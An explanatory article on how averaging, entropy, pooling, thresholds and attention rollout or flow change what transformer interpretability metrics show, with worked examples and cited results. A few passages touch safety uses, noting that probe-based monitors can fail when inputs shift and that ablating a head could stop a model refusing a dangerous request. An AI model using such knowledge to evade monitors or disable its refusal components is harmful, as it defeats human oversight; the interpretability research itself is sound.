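# How averaging, entropy, pooling and thresholds change what interpretability metrics show

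## What an interpretability summary keeps and discards

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. The developers of a large language model choose how to train it, but training sets the billions of numbers it computes with, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out by recording a model's internal values while it runs and relating them to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field with a focus on safety, because a model can behave well in every test and still fail later. Researchers hope that studying a model's internals will give earlier warning.

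BERT, a 2018 language model still used as a test case, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head assigns a weight to every pair of words or word pieces in a text. A passage of 100 such pieces yields 1.44 million weights. Nobody can read that many numbers, so researchers publish an average, a ranking, a coloured map or a list of the components that passed some cut-off. Replacing many measured values with fewer is called aggregation, and the way it is done affects what a reader learns about the model.

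### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies one token position. At every position the model keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, known as the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back:

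$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and $m_\ell$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that treats each position separately. Since the layers only ever add, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and every component's contribution. That is why it makes sense to ask how much a single head contributed. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, which complicates the sum a little.)

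Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. For position $t$, a head computes a score $z_{t,s}$ for each position $s$ that it can read, then turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{e^{z_{t,s}}}{\sum_{r} e^{z_{t,r}}}$$

A head's attention weights are positive and sum to one. The head adds to position $t$ a mixture of information from the other positions, in proportion to these weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head reads from is separate from what it copies and how it writes it. A large attention weight therefore shows that the head read from a token, but not whether the copied information affected the output.

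### Measuring a model's internals

Attention weights come free with every run of the model. Other measurements take more work.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations (its internal values) to predict some property of the text, such as whether it contains a threat. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about that property, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

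A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that represents an activation vector using a few active entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature and has an activation value at every token position. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a writing style.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with a neutral value, to see what changes. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each attention head's output by 1 to keep the head or 0 to remove it, then scored the model again.

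Activation patching replaces one of a model's internal values with the value it had on another input. A researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is", save one attention head's output, and insert it while the model processes "The capital of Italy is". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that head carries information about the country.

An attribution score estimates the effect of patching a component. Patching every component in turn is slow because the number of runs grows with the number of components. Attribution patching replaces those runs with one backward pass, which computes gradients, and uses the gradients to approximate each effect as linear. The approximation can be inaccurate, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a way to flag suspect scores and correct them. A score is positive if the component pushes the output towards the answer in question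 and negative if it pushes the output away.

### Collapsing a table

A measurement usually belongs to a particular example $x$, token position $t$, head $h$ and layer $\ell$, so the full record is a table with entries $m(x, t, h, \ell)$. Attention weights have two token positions, and SAE features have a feature number in place of a head. A summary collapses one or more of these indexes. Averaging over $t$ leaves one number per example, head and layer. Averaging over $x$ as well leaves one per head and layer, which fits on a page as a coloured grid.

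*A Survey of Distributed Data Aggregation Algorithms* (2011), a computer networking paper, defines an aggregation function as one that takes a multiset, an unordered collection whose values may repeat, and returns an output that is normally much smaller. Because a multiset has no order, it doesn't record which token or head each value came from.

*An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) describes the usual steps for summarizing attention weights: combine the heads in each layer, combine the layers, then reduce the remaining matrix to one score per token. The paper considers averaging, multiplying or selecting a single head or layer at each of the first two steps, and four ways of getting token scores from the matrix. With $H$ heads per layer and $M$ layers, that makes $(2+H) \times (2+M) \times 4$ combinations, or 784 for BERT. All of them use the same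 weights, but each can rank the importance of a text's words differently.

### Mean, maximum, entropy and threshold

Four operators do most of the work. For values $v_1, \dots, v_n$ they are:

| Operator | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i$ | How much on average? |
| Maximum | $\max_i v_i$ | How much at the most extreme point? |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i = v_i / \sum_j v_j$ | How spread out? |
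| Threshold | the number of $i$ with $v_i > \tau$ | How many above a line? |

Entropy requires values that are zero or positive. It is zero when one item has all the weight and highest, at $\log_2 n$, when all $n$ items have equal weight. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$.

These operators appear throughout the literature, and different calculations sometimes share a name. *AttViz* (Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues, 2020) presents a viewer that lets users switch between the mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation and entropy of the attention a token gets from different heads. Its entropy formula counts how often each value recurs among the heads. If no value recurs, the result is the same whatever the values are, so it does not measure spread in the sense above. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the mean absolute score and a normalised entropy to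 summarise large matrices of attribution scores between steps of a model's written reasoning.

A small example shows how the operators differ. Suppose a model has two heads and has read four tokens, and a researcher records how much weight each head gives to each token from the last position. Here are three possible results:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, head 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
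| Case A, head 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Case B, head 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Case B, head 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Case C, head 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Case C, head 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In case A the heads concentrate on opposite ends of the text. In case B each head divides its weight between the two ends, and in case C both concentrate on the first token. The operators give:

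| Summary | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over heads, token by token | 0.40, 0.10, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Mean of all eight weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Maximum of all eight weights | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Entropy of each head, in bits | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.36 |
| Weights above 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Weights above 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Averaging over heads makes A and B identical. A and C have the same maximum, entropy and threshold counts. The mean of all eight weights is always 0.25 because each head's weights sum to one, so it can't distinguish any of the three. B has the fewest weights above 0.5 but the most above 0.3, so changing the threshold reverses the ranking.

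In a graph neural network, each node merges messages from its neighbours, and the operator that merges them limits what the network can tell apart. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* that the mean keeps proportions but loses counts, so one red and one green neighbour give the same mean as two of each. The maximum keeps only the distinct values that occur. On two sets of graphs from Reddit, where every node started with the same value, networks that averaged scored 50.0% and 20.0%, the same as guessing among two and five classes, because later processing could not recover the counts that averaging had removed. Networks that summed scored 92.4% and 57.5%.

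Summing provably preserves a whole collection of values if they come from a countable set and each is suitably transformed first. But a language model's activations vary continuously. For continuous values, Corso, Cavalleri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets* that telling apart every collection of $n$ real numbers takes at least $n$ continuous summaries. If a probe scores each of a thousand tokens, the summary would need at least a thousand numbers, as many as there are scores. With fewer, some texts with different scores get the same summary, so the researcher has to choose which differences to lose.

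### The order of operations

Most published summaries apply several operators in a row, and the result can depend on which comes first. Take a head with an attribution score of +3 at one token and −3 at another. Averaging gives 0, and the absolute value of 0 is 0. Taking absolute values first and then averaging gives 3. In general

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i\right| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |v_i|$$

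and the two sides agree only if no two values have opposite signs. The left side measures the net push and the right side measures how strongly the head acts in either direction. Both are reasonable things to want, but a head that scores 0 on the first will drop to the bottom of a ranking even if it matters at every token.

Michel and colleagues scored each attention head by how sensitive the model's error was to that head's switch. They found it crucial to take the absolute value for every example before averaging, because large positive and large negative contributions from different examples would otherwise have cancelled out.

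A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers credit with a task. Searches for circuits commonly give each connection one score for the whole text. If that score is a sum of signed scores over token positions, positive and negative values cancel. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that this cancellation removed between 7% and 13% of the scores' total absolute size in five models. That loss is modest, but it is a total over many connections, and a few of them could lose nearly all of their score.

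The timing of the sum matters too. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in diffusion models, builds its graph position by position and then sums across positions. If it summed first, a source whose scores cancelled across positions would never enter the graph.

Taking absolute values before averaging can give a different result from taking them afterward. This is the best-known case, but the same is true of maximums and entropy. In case A above, taking each head's maximum and then averaging gives 0.70, while averaging the heads and then taking the maximum gives 0.40. The two heads each have an entropy of 1.36 bits, while their averaged map has 1.72 bits.

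### Hiding structure and inventing it

Cases A and B had the same head-averaged map even though their measurements differed. A second summary will often show a difference that was lost in the first, as the maximum does here.

The same map can also suggest a pattern that no individual head has. It puts 0.40 on the first token and 0.40 on the last, which suggests a head that divides its weight between the two. That is accurate in case B, but in case A no head does this, and the averaging produced the pattern. Averaging over examples can have the same effect. If a model answers half of its prompts through one head and half through another, the average shows both heads working at half strength, which happens on no prompt. Thresholds create false structure by splitting a smooth range of values into two groups with a sharp edge between them. To catch a false pattern, a researcher has to check whether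 any individual head, token or example resembles the summary.

Averaged activations can correlate with a property of the input even when the model has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT with random weights, averaged the activations over the tokens, and tested many directions in each layer for a correlation with the sentence's sentiment. Some directions passed the usual significance threshold, and a probe also did better than a trivial baseline.

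The two results need different explanations. With a 5% threshold, about one test in twenty passes by chance, and a standard correction for multiple tests removes such findings. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because a random network still carries information about its input words, and words such as "awful" indicate sentiment. The information may therefore be real even though the network never learned to compute sentiment. The authors recommend running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model and reporting how far the trained model exceeds it.

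### Causal facts

A causal fact is a statement of what a model would output on a given input if someone changed a named internal value. We write this output as $y_{v \leftarrow v'}(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the input and the value $v$ has been changed to $v'$. For example, "setting this head's output to zero would turn the refusal of this prompt into an answer" is a causal fact. A finding that the head is more active on prompts the model refuses is only a correlation, since the head could be responding to rude wording that happens to accompany harmful requests.

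In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung covers associations, such as a probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations. The middle rung covers the effects of interventions, typically averaged over a set of prompts, such as the finding that patching a layer changes how often the model refuses. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its safeguards. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on the next. The researchers checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary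 than to bad experiments.

The middle rung, intervention, already involves an aggregation. Suppose a patch raises the chance of refusal by 20 percentage points on half of the prompts and lowers it by 20 points on the other half. The average effect is zero, so reporting only the average discards the causal effect measured on each prompt. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is a serious obstacle for interventions that nobody has carried out, but anyone with full access to a model can rerun the same prompt with one value changed and observe the result. Extending such single-prompt results to new prompts is harder.

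Safety claims usually rest on causal facts. Someone who says that a component makes a model refuse dangerous requests is predicting what would happen if an attacker suppressed that component. A monitor that raises an alarm when a probe's score is high can rely on correlation, but only while the correlation lasts, and Joshi and colleagues cite probes that failed once the inputs changed. A summary that supports a safety claim should therefore distinguish cases that differ in the relevant causal facts. Researchers can test whether it does by repeating the intervention on cases that the summary groups together.

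Cases A and B have the same head-averaged attention map, but ablation can affect them differently. Suppose that token 1 is the word that makes a request dangerous, and that both heads copy the same information from any token they read. Ablating head 1 leaves only head 2's weight on that word, which is 0.10 in case A and 0.40 in case B. The model in case A might well stop refusing the request while the model in case B still refuses.

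## Combining attention maps across heads and layers

A text classifier built on BERT makes its decision from the vector at a special token called CLS, placed before the text. Someone trying to find which words led to the decision would like one score per word, but the model produces 144 attention matrices, one for each head in each layer. A simple shortcut is to average the heads in the last layer and read the row for CLS. But by then the vector at each word's position also holds information from other words, so a large weight on the position of "film" may reflect information from "dull" that a head in an earlier layer copied there.

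In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout and attention flow, two ways of tracing attention back through the layers to the input words.

### Rollout and flow

Both methods start by averaging the heads in each layer. They then allow for the residual stream by giving each position's own vector and the heads' output equal shares:

$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{2} I + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(\ell,h)}$$

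Here $A^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $H$ is the number of heads per layer. The identity matrix $I$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each position keeps half of its own content. Rollout multiplies the matrices of all $M$ layers:

$$R = \hat A^{(M)} \hat A^{(M-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

The entry $R_{t,s}$ is the score of input token $s$ for position $t$. Matrix multiplication adds up every route from $s$ to $t$, and each route contributes the product of the weights along it. If position $t$ takes 0.3 of its content from position $u$, and $u$ took 0.2 of its content from $s$, that route adds 0.06. Each row of $R$ sums to one, so the scores look like percentages.

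Attention flow treats the same matrices as a network of pipes, with each weight as a pipe's capacity. The score is the largest amount that can travel from $s$ to $t$:

$$F_{t,s} = \max_f \sum_u f_1(u,s) \quad \text{with} \quad 0 \le f_\ell(u,v) \le \hat A^{(\ell)}_{u,v}$$

where $f_\ell(u,v)$ is the amount going from position $v$ to position $u$ in layer $\ell$, all of it ends at $t$, and whatever enters a position on the way must also leave it. A route can carry as much as its narrowest step allows, so the route above carries 0.2. Routes that share a step must also share its capacity.

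According to Abnar and Zuidema, rollout takes on the order of $M n^2$ operations and flow takes on the order of $M^2 n^4$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Doubling the length of a text therefore multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) timed both methods on short question-answering prompts. Rollout took 0.1 milliseconds per prompt, and flow took about 73 seconds.

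### What averaging the heads assumes

Expanding the product shows what rollout does with the heads. Treat the residual connection as an extra head, numbered 0, whose attention matrix is always $I$. Then

$$R = \sum_{h_1=0}^{H} \cdots \sum_{h_M=0}^{H} \frac{1}{2^M H^k}\, A^{(M,h_M)} \cdots A^{(1,h_1)}$$

where $k$ is the number of layers in which the sequence goes through a real head. Averaging the heads and then multiplying the layers is the same as following every possible sequence of heads through the model and taking a weighted average of the results. BERT has $13^{12}$ such sequences, or about 23 trillion. The weights depend only on $k$, so head 3 in one layer followed by head 8 in the next counts exactly as much as head 3 followed by head 9.

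In the model itself, these pairings can differ enormously. Each head multiplies what it reads by a matrix $W^{(\ell,h)}$, which determines what part of the vector it picks up and where in the residual stream it writes the result. If we hold the attention weights fixed and leave out the feed-forward networks and the rescaling steps, a token with starting vector $e_s$ contributes this to position $t$:

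$$\sum_{h_1,\dots,h_M} \left[A^{(M,h_M)} \cdots A^{(1,h_1)}\right]_{t,s} W^{(M,h_M)} \cdots W^{(1,h_1)}\, e_s$$

Rollout replaces the whole product of $W$ matrices, where $W$ is the identity for the residual connection, with the constant $1/(2^M H^k)$. The true product is zero if a later head reads only from parts of the vector that the earlier head never writes to. If the later head reads the earlier head's output and passes it on, the pair acts as what *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), following Elhage and colleagues, calls a "virtual attention head". In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) give the extreme counterexample of an attention block whose value matrix is zero, which still has a normal attention pattern but moves no information.

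A four-token example shows the consequence. In layer 1, head 1 copies token 1 into position 3, and head 2 copies token 2 into position 3, both with a weight of 1. The two heads write to separate parts of the vector. Position 4 attends only to itself. In layer 2 there is a single head, which reads position 3 from position 4 with a weight of 1, but its matrix picks up only the part that head 1 wrote. The rollout scores are:

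| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 3 after layer 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Position 4 after layer 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Tokens 1 and 2 get equal credit. Attention flow also scores them equally, at 0.25 each. But if the attention weights stay the same, replacing token 1 changes the layer 2 head's output at position 4, while replacing token 2 changes nothing there.

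Suppose the layer 2 head picks up head 2's part instead. Every attention weight and score stays the same, but token 2 is now the one that matters. No method that uses attention weights alone can tell these two models apart, even if it keeps all the heads separate.

Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity. They also described a variant that examines one head at a time in the layer of interest and combines the heads in all the layers below. The variant combines the heads in the lower layers because the feed-forward network mixes their outputs, so following one head through several layers in isolation would also be wrong.

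### The 2020 results

Abnar and Zuidema first tested rollout and flow on a small transformer, with 6 layers of 8 heads, that they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a blank token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Then they compared the ranking of words by this change with the ranking by attention, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Over 2,000 sentences, the correlation was 0.29 for attention in the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

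That is a large improvement over the last layer, but plain attention in the first layer had already scored 0.69, so using the first layer alone would have worked about as well on this task. Each position still holds its own word at that point, so attention doesn't need to be traced back to the input words.

The advantage of rollout and flow over plain attention nearly disappeared on a larger model. For DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT tested on film-review sentiment, the last layer's correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for plain attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The correlations varied across the 100 examples tested, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The switch to input gradients as the comparison explains only part of the drop, since the small model's correlations with input gradients were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61.

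Both models were encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Chatbots and other text generators are usually decoders, in which a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would be biased towards the first tokens in a decoder, and that users should first correct for how many positions each token can reach.

### Weighting and selecting heads

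One family of repairs measures how much information a head moves as well as where it looks. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, built on earlier work that replaced the attention weight with the length, or norm, of the vector that actually arrives:

$$N^{(\ell)}_{t,s} = \left\| \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,s}\, W^{(\ell,h)} v_s \right\|$$

Here $v_s$ is the vector at position $s$ when it enters the layer. The heads' vectors are added before the norm is taken, so two heads that write opposite things cancel, as they do in the model. GlobEnc also includes the real residual vector in place of the fixed half, along with the layer's two normalisation steps, and then multiplies the layers as rollout does. Modarressi and colleagues compared several versions with a gradient-based score on three BERT classifiers, for sentiment (SST-2), logical inference (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain):

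| What goes into each layer's matrix | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, fixed half residual (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms, fixed half residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, real residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms, real residual, first normalisation only | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
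| Norms, real residual, both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Standard rollout did no better than chance on two of the three tasks. Including the norms and the real residual each helped a great deal. Adding only the first of the two normalisation steps ruined the result, apparently because a few extreme weights in the two steps offset each other. A method can therefore get worse when it accounts for more of the model. The comparison is limited because it relies on gradients, which are themselves approximations, and nobody checked the results by replacing words.

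Using norms solves Huan and Yuan's problem, because a head with a zero value matrix gets a score of zero, but it does not solve the problem in the four-token example. If tokens 1 and 2 add vectors of equal length to position 3, their scores still tie, because a norm measures the length of a vector but not which of its components are large. The next layer's matrix then multiplies both scores by the same number.

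Other fixes weight the heads unequally. *GMAR* (2025), a method for image transformers, weights heads by their gradients before the rollout step, arguing that equal weights let less relevant heads dilute the important ones. The gradients also make the map specific to one answer, whereas rollout alone gives the same map for every answer. In a text generator, this calculation has to be repeated for every new token, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) also starts from the fact that heads differ in role and usefulness, and cites earlier findings that attention-based methods were accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others.

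A researcher can also take the maximum attention weight across heads, multiply the heads' weights together or use a single head. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analysed a one-layer classifier mathematically and found that the mean and the maximum can give very different explanations. Neither can be negative, so neither can show that a word counted against the prediction. In one example review, both ranked "popular" as the most important word, but none of the gradient or word-removal methods did.

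For each text, the method of Mylonas and colleagues tries every combination of operations (784 for BERT) and keeps the one whose scores best match the effect of replacing each word with a blank token. They also checked which choices best matched the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. Averaging the heads was best more often than any other option, but in only 27% of cases, and multiplying them was best in 1%. A single head was best in the remaining 72% or so, but the best head varied, and most heads were best in between 5% and 7% of cases. Across layers, averaging was best in 36% of cases.

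Choosing how to combine the attention maps for each text, instead of averaging them all, raised BERT's score on the word-replacement measure from 0.246 to 0.636 on an inference dataset. Some gain was certain, because the method picked the best of hundreds of options by that same measure. Agreement with the annotators rose from 0.411 to 0.500 on the same dataset but fell from 0.554 to 0.511 on a set of cancer abstracts. The search is also slow, taking 132 seconds for an average film review, because it has to run the word replacements. Those replacements already directly measure each word's effect, which the attention map was supposed to estimate.

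### How depth turns rollout into a map of position

The more layers rollout multiplies, the less its scores depend on the text. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, explain why the rows of $R$ tend to become alike. Each new layer replaces every row with a weighted average of the existing rows, which can only bring them closer together. They measure the remaining difference with

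$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2} \max_{t,u} \sum_s \left| R_{t,s} - R_{u,s} \right|$$

and prove that when $\kappa$ is small, every row is close to one common profile. The scores then hardly depend on which position the researcher asks about. In their own transformers, which predicted people's age from metabolic measurements, this convergence grew stronger with depth. A common profile is not evidence that a model has learned anything, since multiplication alone can produce it. Biccari and colleagues use rollout to describe how attention spreads, and they say that its scores are not causal effects, because it leaves out the value and output projections, the normalisation and the feed-forward networks.

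In a decoder, the first position can read only itself. If all the rows converge, they must therefore converge on the first token. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out how quickly this happens when every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it, with no residual connection. After $L$ layers, the influence on the final position of a token at relative position $x$ (0 for the start of the text, 1 for the end) has density

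$$\rho_L(x) = \frac{1}{(L-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{L-1}$$

By this formula, the first tenth of the text has 10% of the influence after one layer, 33% after two and 80% after four, even though each position attends equally to all the tokens available to it.

Residual connections slow rollout's drift toward the first token, but giving them a fixed half of the weight doesn't stop it. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) proved that with any fixed share for attention, rollout puts all its weight on the first token as the number of layers grows, given some bounds on the model's matrices. They then compared rollout's average profile over positions with the profile of measured gradients in ten decoder models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured the difference as the average distance that influence would have to move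 to turn one profile into the other, as a share of the text's length. This distance was 0.60 with the fixed half, hardly better than the 0.62 they got by ignoring the residual connection. It fell to 0.09 when they used each layer's measured balance between attention and the residual stream.

This repair gets the average effect of position right. By design, averaging over 1,000 prompts removes information about which word mattered in a particular text.

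Individual maps show the same problem. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows rollout maps for three encoders and three decoders. Most of the weight in these maps falls on a few unimportant tokens, known as attention sinks, and maps of different sentences were hard to tell apart.

### Testing rollout on decoder models

Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They gave 576 prompts, each asking for a fact stated in its text, to four decoder models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. In each prompt, they replaced each of 12 tokens with a random token of the same kind and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They did this twice per token with different replacements. The two rankings of the tokens by effect agreed at 0.59 to 0.71, which indicates how noisy a single replacement is.

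The table gives the average Spearman correlation with the measured effects. RIFT is the method that Jin and colleagues propose.

| Task | Prompts | Rollout | Flow | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | 283 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Look up a value in two steps | 34 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.68 |
| Recall the first of two values | 131 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| Questions on Wikipedia paragraphs | 128 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.68 |

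In 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest. This happens because earlier tokens have more routes to the answer. With $M$ layers, a token $d$ positions before the answer has $\binom{d+M-1}{M-1}$ routes to it. In a model with 28 layers, the previous token has 28 routes and a token 100 positions back has about $3 \times 10^{27}$. If all the weights were equal, rollout would grow in proportion to the number of routes, and flow would grow linearly with distance. Abnar and Zuidema's warning was correct, although Jin and colleagues tested the standard methods without the position correction that Abnar and Zuidema recommended.

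RIFT scores a token by its single best route. It treats each weight as an electrical conductance, adds up the resistances along a route, and finds the route $P$ with the lowest total:

$$\text{RIFT}(s) = \left( \min_{P} \sum_{\ell=1}^{M} \frac{1}{\hat A^{(\ell)}_P} \right)^{-1}$$

where $\hat A^{(\ell)}_P$ is the weight of the route's step in layer $\ell$. One weak step makes the whole route expensive, and extra routes add nothing. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT ranked the answer word first in 115 of 128 prompts, while rollout and flow each did so in at most 13 of the 64 prompts for either model. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, also gave up the sum over routes. They score a token by how consistently the output position attends to it from layer to layer.

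RIFT uses the same head-averaged matrices as rollout and gives the residual connection the same fixed weight of one half, so its improvement over rollout came entirely from how it combines the layers. Replacing the attention weights with norms made little difference on the synthetic tasks and slightly worsened the results on Wikipedia text.

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on four decoder models, and rollout also came last on all four. They joined an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer to a question, and checked which of the two each method scored higher. This is weaker evidence, because it compares scores with annotations and not with the effect of changing the input. The size of the gaps is also hard to interpret, because several methods get results above 2 on a metric that, as defined, should not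 exceed 1 when attribution scores are never negative. Rollout's performance also varies between settings. Jin and colleagues cite the same paper for an agreement of about 0.5 between rollout and patching, and attribute their own lower figures to prompts in which the relevant fact could appear anywhere.

How a researcher removes information can also change which explanation method scores better. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested explanations of four image classifiers by deleting the pixels that each explanation ranked highest. When they set the pixels to zero, rollout on a vision transformer did better than a gradient method on the other three networks. When they blurred the pixels instead, the order reversed.

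For decoders, the largest gap in the evidence is about information that travels in several steps. In at least 94% of Jin and colleagues' prompts, RIFT's best route from the answer token went directly to the final position, so it hardly mattered which heads read from which. In the four-token example, where everything passes through position 3, RIFT would give tokens 1 and 2 equal scores, just as rollout does. A model could well use such indirect routes when it assembles a request's dangerous meaning from several words. To find out which words mattered, the researcher would have to replace them or patch the position they pass through.

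## Measuring how focused a head is with entropy

Rollout and its successors trace where information came from. Researchers often want something simpler, a single number for how concentrated a head's attention is, and they usually choose entropy. For the row of weights that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ uses at position $t$, it is

$$H^{(\ell,h)}_t = -\sum_s A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,s} \log_2 A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,s}$$

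where tokens with zero weight add nothing. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens. A head at 3 bits is as spread out as one that divides its weight equally among 8.

Shuffling the attention weights among the tokens doesn't change their entropy, so entropy doesn't measure where the head attends. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) therefore pairs entropy with a measure of distance, since a head that attends only to neighbouring tokens can still have high entropy if it spreads its weight over many of them.

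### Averaging the weights or the entropies

BERT produces 14,400 rows of attention for a text of 100 tokens. To get one number per head, layer or model, a researcher can compute each row's entropy and average the results, or average the rows and compute the entropy of that average.

Papers use the name attention entropy whether they average before or after taking the entropy. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) takes the entropy for each head and position, averages over both, and sums over layers. *Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023) averages the heads in each layer first, then applies a second softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, before taking the entropy. The second softmax flattens the weights severely because its inputs all lie between 0 and 1. With 8 tokens, the entropy of a row with all its weight on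 one token rises from 0 bits to 2.88, close to the maximum of 3.

Averaging the rows first never gives a lower number than averaging the entropies, and usually gives a higher one. To see why, take $K$ rows $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(K)}$ over the same tokens and call their average $\bar p$. Because $\bar p_s$ is the mean of the $p^{(k)}_s$,

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_s \bar p_s \log_2 \bar p_s = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sum_s p^{(k)}_s \log_2 \bar p_s$$

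Subtracting the average entropy of the rows leaves

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p^{(k)}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sum_s p^{(k)}_s \log_2 \frac{p^{(k)}_s}{\bar p_s}$$

The inner sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of row $k$ from the average. It cannot be negative. Since $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$, summing over the tokens where row $k$ has some weight gives

$$\sum_s p^{(k)}_s \ln \frac{\bar p_s}{p^{(k)}_s} \le \sum_s \left(\bar p_s - p^{(k)}_s\right) \le 0$$

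and turning the fraction upside down reverses the sign. The two orders therefore agree only when all the rows are identical.

The difference between them is the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the rows disagree. It is at most $\log_2 K$, because $\bar p_s$ is never less than $p^{(k)}_s / K$. The gap can therefore be at most 1 bit for two heads and 3.58 bits for the 12 heads in a BERT layer.

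Some pairs of heads show what each order hides:

| Head 1 | Head 2 | Average entropy | Entropy of the average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on token 1 | All on token 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half on token 1, half on token 2 | The same | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All on token 1 | Equally on tokens 1 to 16 | 2 | 2.83 | 0.83 |
| Equally on tokens 1 to 4 | The same | 2 | 2 | 0 |

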